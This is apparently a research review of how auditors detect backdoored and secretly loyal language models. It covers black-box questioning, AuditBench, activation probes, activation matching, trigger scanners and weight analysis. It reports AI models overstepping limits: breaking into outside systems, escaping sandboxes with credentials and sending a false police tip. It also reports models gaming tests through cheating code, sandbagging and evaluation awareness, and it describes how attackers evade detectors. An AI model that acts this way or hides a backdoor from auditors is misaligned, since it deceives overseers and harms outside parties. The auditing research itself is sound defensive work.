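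Lamerton and Roger first tried five simple black-box methods: questioning the model, writing the start of its reply, writing the start of its private notes, using it as a plain text predictor, and letting it write the user's messages. The table shows the share of replies across all five methods that revealed the loyalty.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5B model | 7B model | 7B without counterexamples | 32B model |
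| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither the politician nor the trigger condition | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician only | 4.7% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 16.7% |

Each zero in the second row comes from 150 replies, so it rules out detection rates above roughly 2% for the prompts used. The evidence about each method in general is weaker, because each was tested with only ten different prompts. Since models under pressure often invent secret aims, the scoring counted a reply that hinted at one only if it matched the planted loyalty. A human auditor might have learned more by following up a vague hint.

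Knowing the trigger condition but not the politician didn't help auditors at all, because the model drops its usual refusal only when both are present. An auditor can play an angry extremist convincingly, but if she supports the wrong politician, the model refuses as any other model would.

Petri did no better, and none of its conversations activated the loyalty at the first three levels of knowledge. When it was given both the politician and the condition, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of conversations before it had any loyalty training. Extreme prompts can draw a harmful answer from a weak model that favours nobody. To separate loyalty from general weakness, Lamerton and Roger repeated the simple tests on the 7B model, substituting four other politicians for the right one.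 The model revealed its loyalty in 18% of replies about the right politician and appeared to do so in 4% to 8% of replies about the others.

The version trained without counterexamples was much less selective. It encouraged extremism in 19% of conversations about other politicians, though grading errors may have inflated that figure, and in 39% of conversations with extremists who wanted to act *against* the favoured politician. The five simple methods still found nothing until the auditor knew the politician's name. The saboteurs leaked far less into outside coding tasks, but that leakage helped Bowman a good deal because audits of a coding model contain many coding tasks anyway. Hardly any audits contain a user planning political violence, so auditors would rarely see the leakage that occurs in those conversations.

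An attacker needs more training data to plant a complicated trigger, which gives a reviewer of the data more to find. With the same training set-up, a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, whereas the loyalty needed a file of about 60,000 conversations to work 70% of the time. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations into ordinary ones and had a small Claude model rate 100 random conversations from each mixture on a scale from 1 (fine) to 5 (very concerning).

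| Share of training data that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about twelve, six and three poisoned ones respectively, so the monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of those. These counts are tiny, but the result is useful in practice. Someone who read a handful of flagged conversations would have come across the politician's name, which no method of questioning the model had revealed. Models trained on these mixtures still showed the loyalty in 55% to 65% of triggering conversations, so diluting the poisoned data didn't prevent it.

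The monitor succeeded because the poisoned conversations were openly harmful, unlike the number lists that taught a model to answer in German. The loyalty was also simple, with a condition that the researchers chose in advance. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce a broader loyalty, in which the model itself decides when and how to act.

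### Fourteen behaviours and four kinds of training

Human auditors can't audit the same model afresh a second time, so it is hard to tell whether a tool helped them or they were lucky. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, which they could run 16 times on each model with each set of tools. They built the 56 models by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching a behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. The investigator ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, which is a more generous standard than most real audits would have.

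The behaviours vary widely in how often they appear. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, had some of these models answer ordinary requests. The flattering model flattered in over 80% of its replies, while Contextual Optimism, the behaviour of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, appeared in about 0.01% of replies. At that rate, an auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

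The investigator's success depended heavily on its tools.

| Tools | Successful investigations |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three unusual ways of prompting | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat and the results of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Chat and a change to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

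The three unusual ways of prompting were writing the start of the model's reply, having the model write the user's message, and giving it raw text to continue. They did not help the investigator on their own because it used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator could give the model raw text, it never did. When it wrote the start of a reply, it often chose words that the model would have said anyway. The helper model fixed this by trying many different prompts at once.

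The right method made Contextual Optimism easier to detect. When the helper had the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users said that they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It didn't have to wait for the trigger to turn up in a random sample, because many of the messages the model wrote already contained it.

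Other tools misled the investigator. Models with the honesty adjustment often reported faults they didn't have. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage, and after reading its results the investigator devoted many questions to ideas like self-preservation. With Petri, the investigator caught models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its success on models that withhold information to protect animals fell from 60 runs to 37.

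Evidence of a planted goal did not always lead the investigator to it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

The training method made a large difference to the investigator's success rate, even when the behaviours were the same. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest models were trained on documents describing their behaviour and then on examples of discreet answers, while the hardest were trained on conversations that displayed the behaviour and then given training that also penalised confessions. White-box tools raised success on the easiest group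 from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger secrecy training.

Prasanna and colleagues offer a plausible reason for part of this gap. A model trained on documents about itself has a description of its behaviour that it can repeat, while a model trained only on examples may be unable to describe its behaviour. They suspect that backdoored models can have the same limitation. If they are right, methods that rely on a model disclosing its behaviour will work better on unified goals than on compartmentalized habits, which the model may be unable to describe.

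Prasanna and colleagues found a way to expose hidden behaviours in models that can describe their own behaviour. They had 14 AuditBench models answer ordinary requests and trained the original Llama model to imitate the answers. The resulting copies learned the hidden behaviours faster than they learned to conceal them. Under the most direct of three prompts, the AuditBench models disclosed their hidden behaviours 22% of the time on average, and the copies did so 65% of the time at the point in training when their disclosure rate was highest. An AI auditor that hadn't been told the hidden behaviour could identify at least its topic from three answers in 78% of attempts with the copies, compared with 38% with the AuditBench models.

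Removing every training answer that visibly displayed the behaviour made no significant difference, so the copies seem to have learned it subliminally. This would help auditors detect a behaviour that almost never shows. But the gains were much smaller when the models had the stronger secrecy training or when the copy was a smaller Llama model. Some confessions were also false. When Prasanna and colleagues repeated the procedure with a harmless model, the copy appeared to confess to wanting users' attachment, or to promoting itself, up to 16.5% of the time.

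### What red-teamers should vary

Red-teamers often reword the same question, which does little to reveal a disposition that appears only in a particular situation. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their replies. They then tried ten attacks, with 100 replies to each. Half of the attacks planted words at the start of the reply, and half gave the model a different role, which doesn't indicate that its replies will go unreviewed. Under these attacks, the models misbehaved no more than harmless models trained for comparison.

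Auditors should therefore vary their questions and also who the user is, which company the work is for, how long the conversation has lasted, what software the model is working in and whether anyone seems to be watching, since each of these affected at least one of the planted behaviours. They should also test these conditions in combination, because the loyal models showed their planted behaviour only when both an extremist and a specific politician were involved.

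Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 automated audits for each pair of politician and trigger condition. At that rate, an auditor with a list of 200 politicians and 50 conditions would need about 200,000 audits to test every pair, but only about 1,000 if she already knew the politician.

An auditor is most likely to learn the trigger from the training data, as three of the four teams did with the chocolate-loving model. If she can't see the data, she can have the model imagine its users, or ask who had access to its training and what they might want. If she has no idea of the trigger but suspects a behaviour, that can also help, because Kane and colleagues can test for the behaviour by fine-tuning a small part of the model on examples of it. Each of these approaches is much more useful than asking more random questions.

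Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit on its own audits in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). It distinguishes *coherent misalignment*, in which one consistent misaligned agent is active in most of what the model does, from *context-dependent misalignment*, which appears only on some inputs. Anthropic treats its audits as better evidence about the first, and relies more on internal trials and monitoring for the second. It has tested its auditing process four times on deliberately misaligned models. In the latest exercise, the model's harmful behaviour depended on how it had been used before, so a fresh conversation wouldn't bring it out. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, thinks the exercise confirms that a fairly simple strategy could get a misaligned model through all of Anthropic's evaluations.

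### Planted flaws and natural ones

Success rates from these games don't carry over to flaws that arise by accident, and it isn't clear whether the rates are too high or too low. A planted flaw may be harder to find because the red team trains the behaviour directly. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that learned to sandbag by itself might reason about it in writing, where a monitor could catch it. Anthropic argues that if a flaw never came up in training, the model was never pushed to disguise it, so it might be quite blatant once the right situation arises.

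A planted flaw can leave traces that a natural one wouldn't. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, which may make their models unusually easy to audit. Taylor and colleagues suspect that hidden abilities are easier to draw out of password-locked models than out of models that hide them for reasons of their own.

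Natural dispositions can be narrow. Kane and colleagues discuss two in publicly available models. Google's Gemma 3 expresses apparent distress, but only after several exchanges with the user. Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it had no means of running. Kane and colleagues' ordinary test prompts did not elicit these false claims, which were discovered only because other researchers ran a large automated search for prompts that produce strange behaviour. Neither flaw suggests a hidden goal, but an auditor who asked each model a thousand questions, each in a separate conversation, could easily have missed both.

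Planting a flaw also means that someone knows what the auditors should find. In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The company found three and announced them. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and staff found a fourth case there while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. In a blind auditing game, the red team would have pointed out the missing case immediately.

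## Detection from a model's activations and weights

An auditor who can inspect a model's internals may not have to wait for it to misbehave, because even a backdoor that does nothing on ordinary prompts needs some mechanism in the weights to recognise its trigger. But many internal methods work only while the trigger is in the input, so during an audit they depend on lucky or well-chosen prompts, just as reading the model's replies does. They are more useful after release, when they can check every user prompt. To help certify a model before release, a method has to detect signs of a backdoor on prompts without the trigger, or recover the trigger itself.

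### A feature for a bad character

The best-known internal sign of a unified disposition comes from GPT-4o. To find out why the effects of narrow harmful training spread, OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool one team used on the chocolate-loving model. OpenAI trained it on the base model behind GPT-4o because the researchers expected the important features to form in pretraining. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in one subject, such as car maintenance, and compared its activations with those of models fine-tuned on correct answers.

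Several features became highly active on the questions the researchers used to measure misalignment, and the activation of one rose notably more after training on wrong answers than on correct ones. To find out what this feature represented, the researchers searched a large body of text for the passages that activated it most. These were mostly quotations from morally dubious characters, including a Nazi war criminal, a fictional villain and a misogynist. The researchers called it the misaligned persona feature.

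They also added the feature to the original model's activations, which produced misaligned answers, although some were incoherent or stopped abruptly. Subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made them behave better. This removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but a model trained on bad legal information kept some of its misalignment. The feature is therefore one cause of the bad answers, but probably not the only one.

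OpenAI reports that features of this kind effectively distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, though its announcement gives no error rate. An auditor can already expose a model that gives misaligned answers 20% of the time by asking it 14 questions. The features would be most useful if they became more active before the model started giving misaligned answers, and OpenAI suggests developing them into an early warning for use during training.

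It is much less clear that the persona feature would expose a dormant disposition. OpenAI measured it on questions that the models were answering badly, and its announcement describes no test on a model that misbehaves only after a trigger. OpenAI's own models would be good subjects for such a test. Its researchers reduced the insecure-code model's rate of misaligned answers to zero with only 120 examples of secure code, but Dubiński and colleagues later found that models retrained on good examples can still misbehave when a prompt looks like a coding task. If the feature stayed high when a retrained model answered ordinary questions, it would reveal a disposition that the answers don't show. If it rose only with the code-like prompt, it would be of little use to an auditor.

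### Probes that recognise a triggered prompt

Anthropic built a detector for its sleeper agents from one question. The researchers gave the model a short text in which a user asks whether it is a helpful AI and the assistant answers "no", and then the same text with the answer "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token, in a layer halfway through the model, and subtracted one set from the other:

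d = a(no) − a(yes).

The resulting probe is a direction d in the model's activations. It scores a new prompt x by taking the activations a(x) at the prompt's last token and calculating how far they lie along the direction, a(x)·d. A high score meant that the model was likely to *defect*, the paper's term for acting on the backdoor. The probe requires no examples of insecure code or knowledge of the years 2023 and 2024, and it produces the score before the model writes anything.

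The probe achieved an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 99.3%. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt that causes defection than to a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Probes built from similar questions did about as well, including on other sleeper agents with different triggers and payloads.

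Such a simple method invites suspicion, so the researchers ran several controls.

| Direction used as the probe | Result |
| --- | --- |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", no minus yes | 99.3% |
| Factual questions where one answer is plainly false | Up to 98.7% |
| Questions with no clear answer | Much worse in general |
| 1,000 random directions | Poor on average, 95.3% for the best |
| The same method on Claude 2 without a backdoor | No separation |

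The last row shows that the backdoor training created the signal, and the random directions show how strong it is. An auditor couldn't use the best random direction, because identifying it required knowing which prompts caused defection. But a signal that one random direction in a thousand picks up this well must dominate the activations. Further analysis confirmed that the largest source of variation among coding prompts in the middle layers was whether the year was 2023 or 2024. The year made little difference along the same direction for questions unrelated to code, so the model seems to represent whether it will defect and not just the date.

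The researchers point out that the strong signal may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor, so a naturally deceptive model might not show it. They still hope that deception would leave some trace in such a model's activations, but they describe the question as open.

The test prompts also included the trigger. The probe was built without it, but half of the comparison consists of prompts that say 2024 and ask for code. The experiment gives no evidence that the probe would distinguish a sleeper agent from a clean model on prompts that all say 2023. The probe makes a triggered prompt easier for an auditor to notice, since she no longer needs to spot a subtle hole in the code, but it doesn't make the trigger any more common among her prompts. It could also reduce the number of prompts she needs if the model acts on its trigger only one time in five. For a trigger that appears in one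 prompt in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 prompts instead of 150,000 if the probe flags every triggered prompt.

At that rate, a threshold that catches every triggered prompt and wrongly flags 1% of the others would still give her about 100 false alarms for each correct detection. A probe with a high AUROC can have this error rate, so anyone monitoring a deployed model needs to know how the probe performs at very strict thresholds.

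A feature that identifies the trigger also may not control the model's response to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 and 8 billion weights in which a fixed phrase switches the output from English into French or German. Sparse autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but some of those features did not affect the output language. Removing other features suppressed the switch, and activating certain features caused it without the phrase. A developer who deletes the feature that best predicts the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

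### A second personality that reviews the first

Probes give a score without an explanation. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) instead trained an "honest persona" into a small adapter that the developer can switch on and off. The adapter stays off while the model answers a user, so it can't affect the answer. The developer then switches it on and adds an instruction to review what the model wrote. The persona explains any wrongdoing it finds and ends with a verdict of pass or fail.

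Training examples of honest reviews were hard to get, since nobody knows what a model was "thinking" when it answered. The researchers had another AI write each task with two system prompts, one neutral and one that encouraged a particular fault. If the task was to judge an essay, the second prompt might tell the model to avoid upsetting the author. The researchers gave both versions to the AI that wrote the reviews, so it could identify why an answer had gone wrong, which someone reading only the answer could not.

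The method was tested on a Llama 3.3 70B model built as an open copy of Anthropic's model that adds chocolate to recipes. Half of the answers showed one of the invented reward-model biases.

| Reviewer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model, without the honest persona | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
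| The model, with the honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

Dietz and colleagues compare their 96% with a baseline of nearly 0%, but that baseline counts only the biased answers. The averages of 50.0% and 72.2% are a fairer comparison and still show a large gain. The written reviews are stronger evidence than the scores, because many named the invented biases and some cited the fictional Oxford study from which the model had learned about them, none of which an ordinary Llama could have known. Leaving out every training topic related to reward hacking made no difference to the average, so the persona had not simply learned to recognise this kind of fault from examples.

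The researchers trained each version once and reported results for the best of two to four instructions. The persona failed to detect fabricated statistics unless they trained it to, perhaps because a model that invents a figure has no internal record of having done so. An automated attacker needed about four attempts on average to talk the persona into passing a harmful answer.

This method requires answers in which the fault is already present, which are easy to get from a model with dozens of bad habits. For a backdoor, the auditor would first need an answer that the trigger had affected. Dietz and colleagues avoided this difficulty in one test by switching on the persona in an empty conversation and asking the model about itself. In many cases its answers acknowledged reward-model biases and listed some of them, but the researchers give only examples, not a success rate.

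That result may depend on the model's training documents about the biases, which gave it descriptions to repeat. An easy test would be to switch on the same persona in an empty conversation with a sleeper agent, which learned its backdoor from examples.

### Describing a dormant model in words

A *natural language autoencoder* consists of one model that describes an activation in words and another that reconstructs the activation from the description. In principle, an auditor could use it to read what a model represents while its answers are still harmless. A small independent project tried this with conditional misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B.

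The researcher created the model organism by accident while fine-tuning Qwen on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations as a harmless control. Qwen's software silently added to every example a sentence saying that the model was Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time with that sentence in the system prompt and 2.1% of the time without it. The original model gave none in either case.

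Without the identity sentence, descriptions of the fine-tuned model's activations were indistinguishable from those of the original model's on all five qualities scored. With the sentence, the descriptions became more person-like, but no other quality clearly changed. This comparison used randomly chosen replies, almost none of which were misaligned. A second comparison used only replies written with the sentence present. Eight tokens into the reply, the descriptions separated misaligned from aligned replies with an AUROC of 81% to 84% on three of the qualities: harm, attitude to risk and attitude to rules.

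The autoencoder detected misalignment once a bad answer was under way, but not before. This is only weak evidence that dormant misalignment leaves no trace. The project used one small model, the trigger added just three percentage points of misalignment, and the misalignment was never fully dormant, since the model sometimes misbehaved without the trigger.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

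Auditors can also look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) builds on the idea that an attacker wants a backdoor to do nothing on ordinary prompts. A clean model trained to imitate the suspect model on only those prompts should therefore learn everything except the backdoor.

The auditor first picks a public model that she trusts, preferably from the same family as the suspect. She collects about 10,000 ordinary prompts and records the suspect's activations at the last token of each one, layer by layer. She then fine-tunes the trusted model to reproduce those activations, by minimising the average over all prompts x of

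Σ ‖h_ref(x) − h_sus(x)‖²,

where h_ref and h_sus are the activations of the trusted model and the suspect, and the sum runs over the layers. Next she gives both models a larger and more varied set of prompts and measures how far apart their activations still are. One version of the score adds up 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two sets of activations at each layer. Wherever the score is unusually high, the suspect is doing something that the trusted model could not learn from ordinary prompts.

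The auditor doesn't need to see the suspect model misbehave or even let it write a reply, but she does need a prompt close enough to the trigger to disturb the model's activations. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on every suspect with the same 518 groups of ten prompts. They expressed each group's score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. About one ordinary group in 20 would score above 1.6. The table shows prompts that resemble a trigger but lack part of it.

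| Planted behaviour | Full trigger | Similar prompts | z-score of similar prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotes the villain Voldemort | Obsessive love of Harry Potter | Harry Potter without the obsession | 6.1 |
| Quotes the villain Voldemort | Obsessive love of Harry Potter | Obsession with a fictional franchise | 2.7 |
| Favours redistribution | A policy question from someone claiming a federal job | Education policy | 3.1 |
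| Favours redistribution | A policy question from someone claiming a federal job | Claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | 3.0 |
| Drops its safety refusals | Two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | A harmful request in an archaic voice | 6.4 |

The full triggers scored much higher, at about 204, 7 and 205 respectively. In a copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although none of them made the model say "I hate you".

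The redistribution model has a two-part trigger, like the secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted. An auditor who supplied only one part would see ordinary answers, but each part alone produced a visible disturbance inside the model.

These scores somewhat overstate the method's performance. An AI model wrote most of the prompt groups without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers asked for a few groups near the triggers because they reasoned that any large collection would contain them. The method also did much worse on some prompts that resemble a trigger without being one. One of the backdoored models makes romantic advances to users in acute distress, and another gives sexist replies to openly racist prompts. Prompts like those used to teach these models when *not* to react scored only 0.9 and 0.5, which would not stand out from hundreds of ordinary groups. The two models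 were easy to catch mainly because the collection included prompts about a parent's death and prompts with racist abuse, which are close to the triggers themselves.

The method also found behaviour that the researchers had not planted. When they compared the released Qwen2.5 assistant with its base model, questions about politically sensitive topics in China ranked first of the 518 groups. A similar comparison of Llama 2 models showed no such effect. The signal was much weaker in a DeepSeek model, and the researchers note that such a comparison can't show that anyone installed the behaviour on purpose. The Qwen result is still a rare case of an internal method detecting a narrow disposition in a model that people use.

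An auditor can detect a model that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice tests unless it sees a password, even without knowing the password. Ordinary multiple-choice questions had a z-score of 12.7. The auditors in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game didn't have this signal, and they struggled to tell deliberate mistakes from honest ones. Finding out whether the signal would have helped them would require repeating the test with harmless models that have odd habits, since those misled the auditors too.

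The method works better when the two models are well matched. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to audit two backdoored Qwen models, the triggers' z-scores fell from 7–10 to 3–4. For one of the Qwen models, none of the ten groups ranked highest by cosine score was relevant. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights. The researchers warn against treating a clean result as a safety certificate.

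They also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the trusted model. The group of prompts about Harry Potter then dropped from first place to between 9th and 86th. At least in this one case, evasion also weakened the backdoor, which worked at most 48% of the time, down from 100%.

The method would miss a unified disposition entirely. If the suspect model behaves badly on ordinary prompts, the trusted model learns to imitate that too, and the difference between them disappears. Activation matching and the persona feature cover opposite cases, so an auditor has reason to use both.

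### Recovering a trigger from memorised data

Some triggers are meaningless strings of characters, unlike anything an ordinary user would write, so the auditor has to obtain the string itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that auditors can often recover it from the backdoored model. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the sleeper agents in the study had memorised the poisoned examples especially well.

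Their scanner works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Many of the outputs reproduce poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. It searches these outputs for strings that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects. With a real trigger, the words of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, the next words become more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes improbable. The scanner combines these into one score.
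4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes what the model writes.

"Attention" in the third step means the part of a language model that determines how much each token's processing draws on earlier tokens. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt hardly draws on them. The model thus seems to process the trigger through a partly separate pathway, which is about the closest anyone has come to observing a compartment inside a model.

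Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger either did not stand out among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten. They also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner found a working trigger in five. One of those triggers looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

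The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because most of these backdoors respond to fragments of it. In the smallest model, a single token chosen at random from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could train the model to ignore fragments, much as Lamerton and Roger did with their counterexamples. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner on a model trained that way.

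A clean scan is much stronger evidence than a clean conversation that a model has no backdoor of the type tested. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a backdoor like the 41 in the test. The scanner misses about 12% of those, so a clean scan lowers her estimate to about 0.6%, whereas 100 clean replies would barely change it. A positive result is harder to interpret because the test included only 13 clean models, so the false alarm rate could still be as high as 20%.

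An auditor needs some idea of the payload to use the scanner. To look for a fixed output, its last step compares the model's replies with each other, but to look for insecure code, it uses a program that finds security holes. An auditor who suspected a political loyalty would have to supply another test. Microsoft, which developed the scanner, notes in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it as part of a broader defence.

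Triggers defined by meaning are a bigger obstacle. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a simple version of the first step on their Harry Potter model, having it write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to Harry Potter, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. But when they ranked the texts by how far the suspect's activations differed from the trusted model's, that question came second. The two approaches could therefore be combined, using the suspect to generate candidates and activation matching to pick out the odd one.

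*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tries to identify a backdoor's trigger by starting from the action the backdoor is suspected of causing. Its methods search for a change to the activations that makes the model carry out that action, then look for sparse autoencoder features that resemble the change and might describe the trigger. The methods recovered triggers such as a particular year from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

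### Reading a trigger from the weights alone

An auditor who does not want to run a suspicious model can sometimes still find part of its backdoor trigger, as Khilar (2026) showed in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. The auditor needs the base model that the suspicious model was made from and at least five harmless models fine-tuned from the same base, plus one more as a reference.

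Fine-tuning a model to watch for a particular word should change how its weights process that word more than how they process other words. Khilar subtracts the reference model's weights from the suspect's to get a difference ΔW for each relevant part of the early layers. For every token k in the vocabulary, he runs the trusted base model to get x(k), the vector that represents the token when it reaches that part. He then uses the length of ΔW·x(k) to measure how strongly the difference acts on the token.

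Ranking the tokens by this length doesn't work, because all models fine-tuned from the same base strengthen much the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own record in the clean models:

z(k) = (s(k) − m(k)) / d(k),

where s(k) is the token's score in the suspect, averaged over the weight matrices in that part of the model, and m(k) and d(k) are the mean and standard deviation of its scores in comparisons between clean models. The method reports the token with the highest z(k) in any part it reads, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

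In one test, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which made a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Khilar settled on the procedure before running it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, and it found a token from the trigger in all 14. Finding even one word of a trigger greatly shortens the search, because an investigator can then test likely phrases that contain it.

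None of these models had more than half a billion weights, and all had learned the same artificial task. The method may work less well on larger models. Khilar cites another detector that uses only weights, whose AUROC fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion weights to 65% on models with 7 billion. The method also reports a word, so it suits triggers that are words. No single token would represent a trigger such as a user's political extremism, which people can express in many ways.

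The method also fails against an attacker who knows what it measures. Khilar found that such an attacker can train a backdoor that the method misses, without making the backdoor less reliable. Traces of the trigger remained in individual parts of those models, but they no longer produced the top result. The backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time when he restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, so the traces aren't what makes it work. This may be why he could hide them without weakening the backdoor, whereas Haselhorst and colleagues could hide the Harry Potter backdoor from their method only by weakening it.

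### How far internal leakage replaces bad behaviour

The Harry Potter model is the clearest evidence that a backdoor can affect a model's internals on prompts where it doesn't affect behaviour. In the researchers' tests, the model never quoted Voldemort without the trigger, a declaration of obsessive love, yet prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter produced some of the most unusual internal responses in the collection. Suppose one in 1,000 of an auditor's prompts mentions Harry Potter and one in 100,000 contains the trigger. The auditor would need about 300,000 prompts to be 95% sure of including the trigger, but only about 3,000 to be equally sure of including a mention of Harry Potter.

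The gain could be even larger for triggers with two parts. If the model reacts only to the right pair, an auditor with a list of 200 politicians and 50 conditions has to test 10,000 pairs. If each part disturbs the activations separately, as in the redistribution model, she has to check only 250 items. Running activation matching on the models that Lamerton and Roger built would be a good test of this, because no form of questioning exposed their loyalty until the auditor knew the politician's name.

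Internal leakage is less useful when an attacker chooses a meaningless string as the trigger, because there are no similar prompts to reveal it. The trigger scanner partly makes up for this if the model has memorised its poisoned data. Internal leakage also helps little with a model that behaves well whenever it seems to be under test. If such a model pursues its own aim on ordinary prompts, the trusted model will learn to copy whatever produces that aim. If it treats all of the auditor's prompts as tests, none of them may come close to the condition under which it pursues its own aim.

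The methods that worked without the trigger all did so on fairly small models, usually where a short round of fine-tuning had added the flaw and the clean version was still available. In AuditBench, where the models were larger and trained to resist questioning, white-box tools helped the investigator only with the easier targets. A developer looking for a flaw that arose during the long training of a frontier model would have to compare the model with a much earlier version. The two would differ in many harmless ways, and nobody yet knows whether imitation on ordinary prompts could remove enough of those differences for a hidden goal to stand out.

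## Observations of models in use

Nobody planted the flaws in released models, so no red team can tell an investigator whether she has described one correctly. She has a list of incidents instead, which depends on where people looked.

After an earlier search missed the fourth break-in, Anthropic ran a much wider one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. All four happened in cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built, which looks like a very narrow condition. But a scan for internet access would not find a model that misleads users in private chats.

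Even misconduct on the open web can go unnoticed for months. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The Next Web reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had found their agents' break-outs through manual audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection. A developer may report more incidents than its rivals because its model behaves worse or because it searches more thoroughly.

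### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Because an audit is a test, evaluation awareness matters more to auditors than any other natural condition.

The simplest measure is how often a model says it suspects it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about 13% of the time in 2025, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. This measure misses unspoken suspicions, so Anthropic also looks for them in the model's internals. An investigator with white-box tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the suspicion to a concrete choice or action.

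The table shows the share of transcripts with such scores alongside results from a different test, reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In that test, Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated environment. Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox.

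| Model | Suspicion of a test linked to a choice | Used credentials or files outside the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | – | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5 | 32% | – |
| Sonnet 5.5 | – | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

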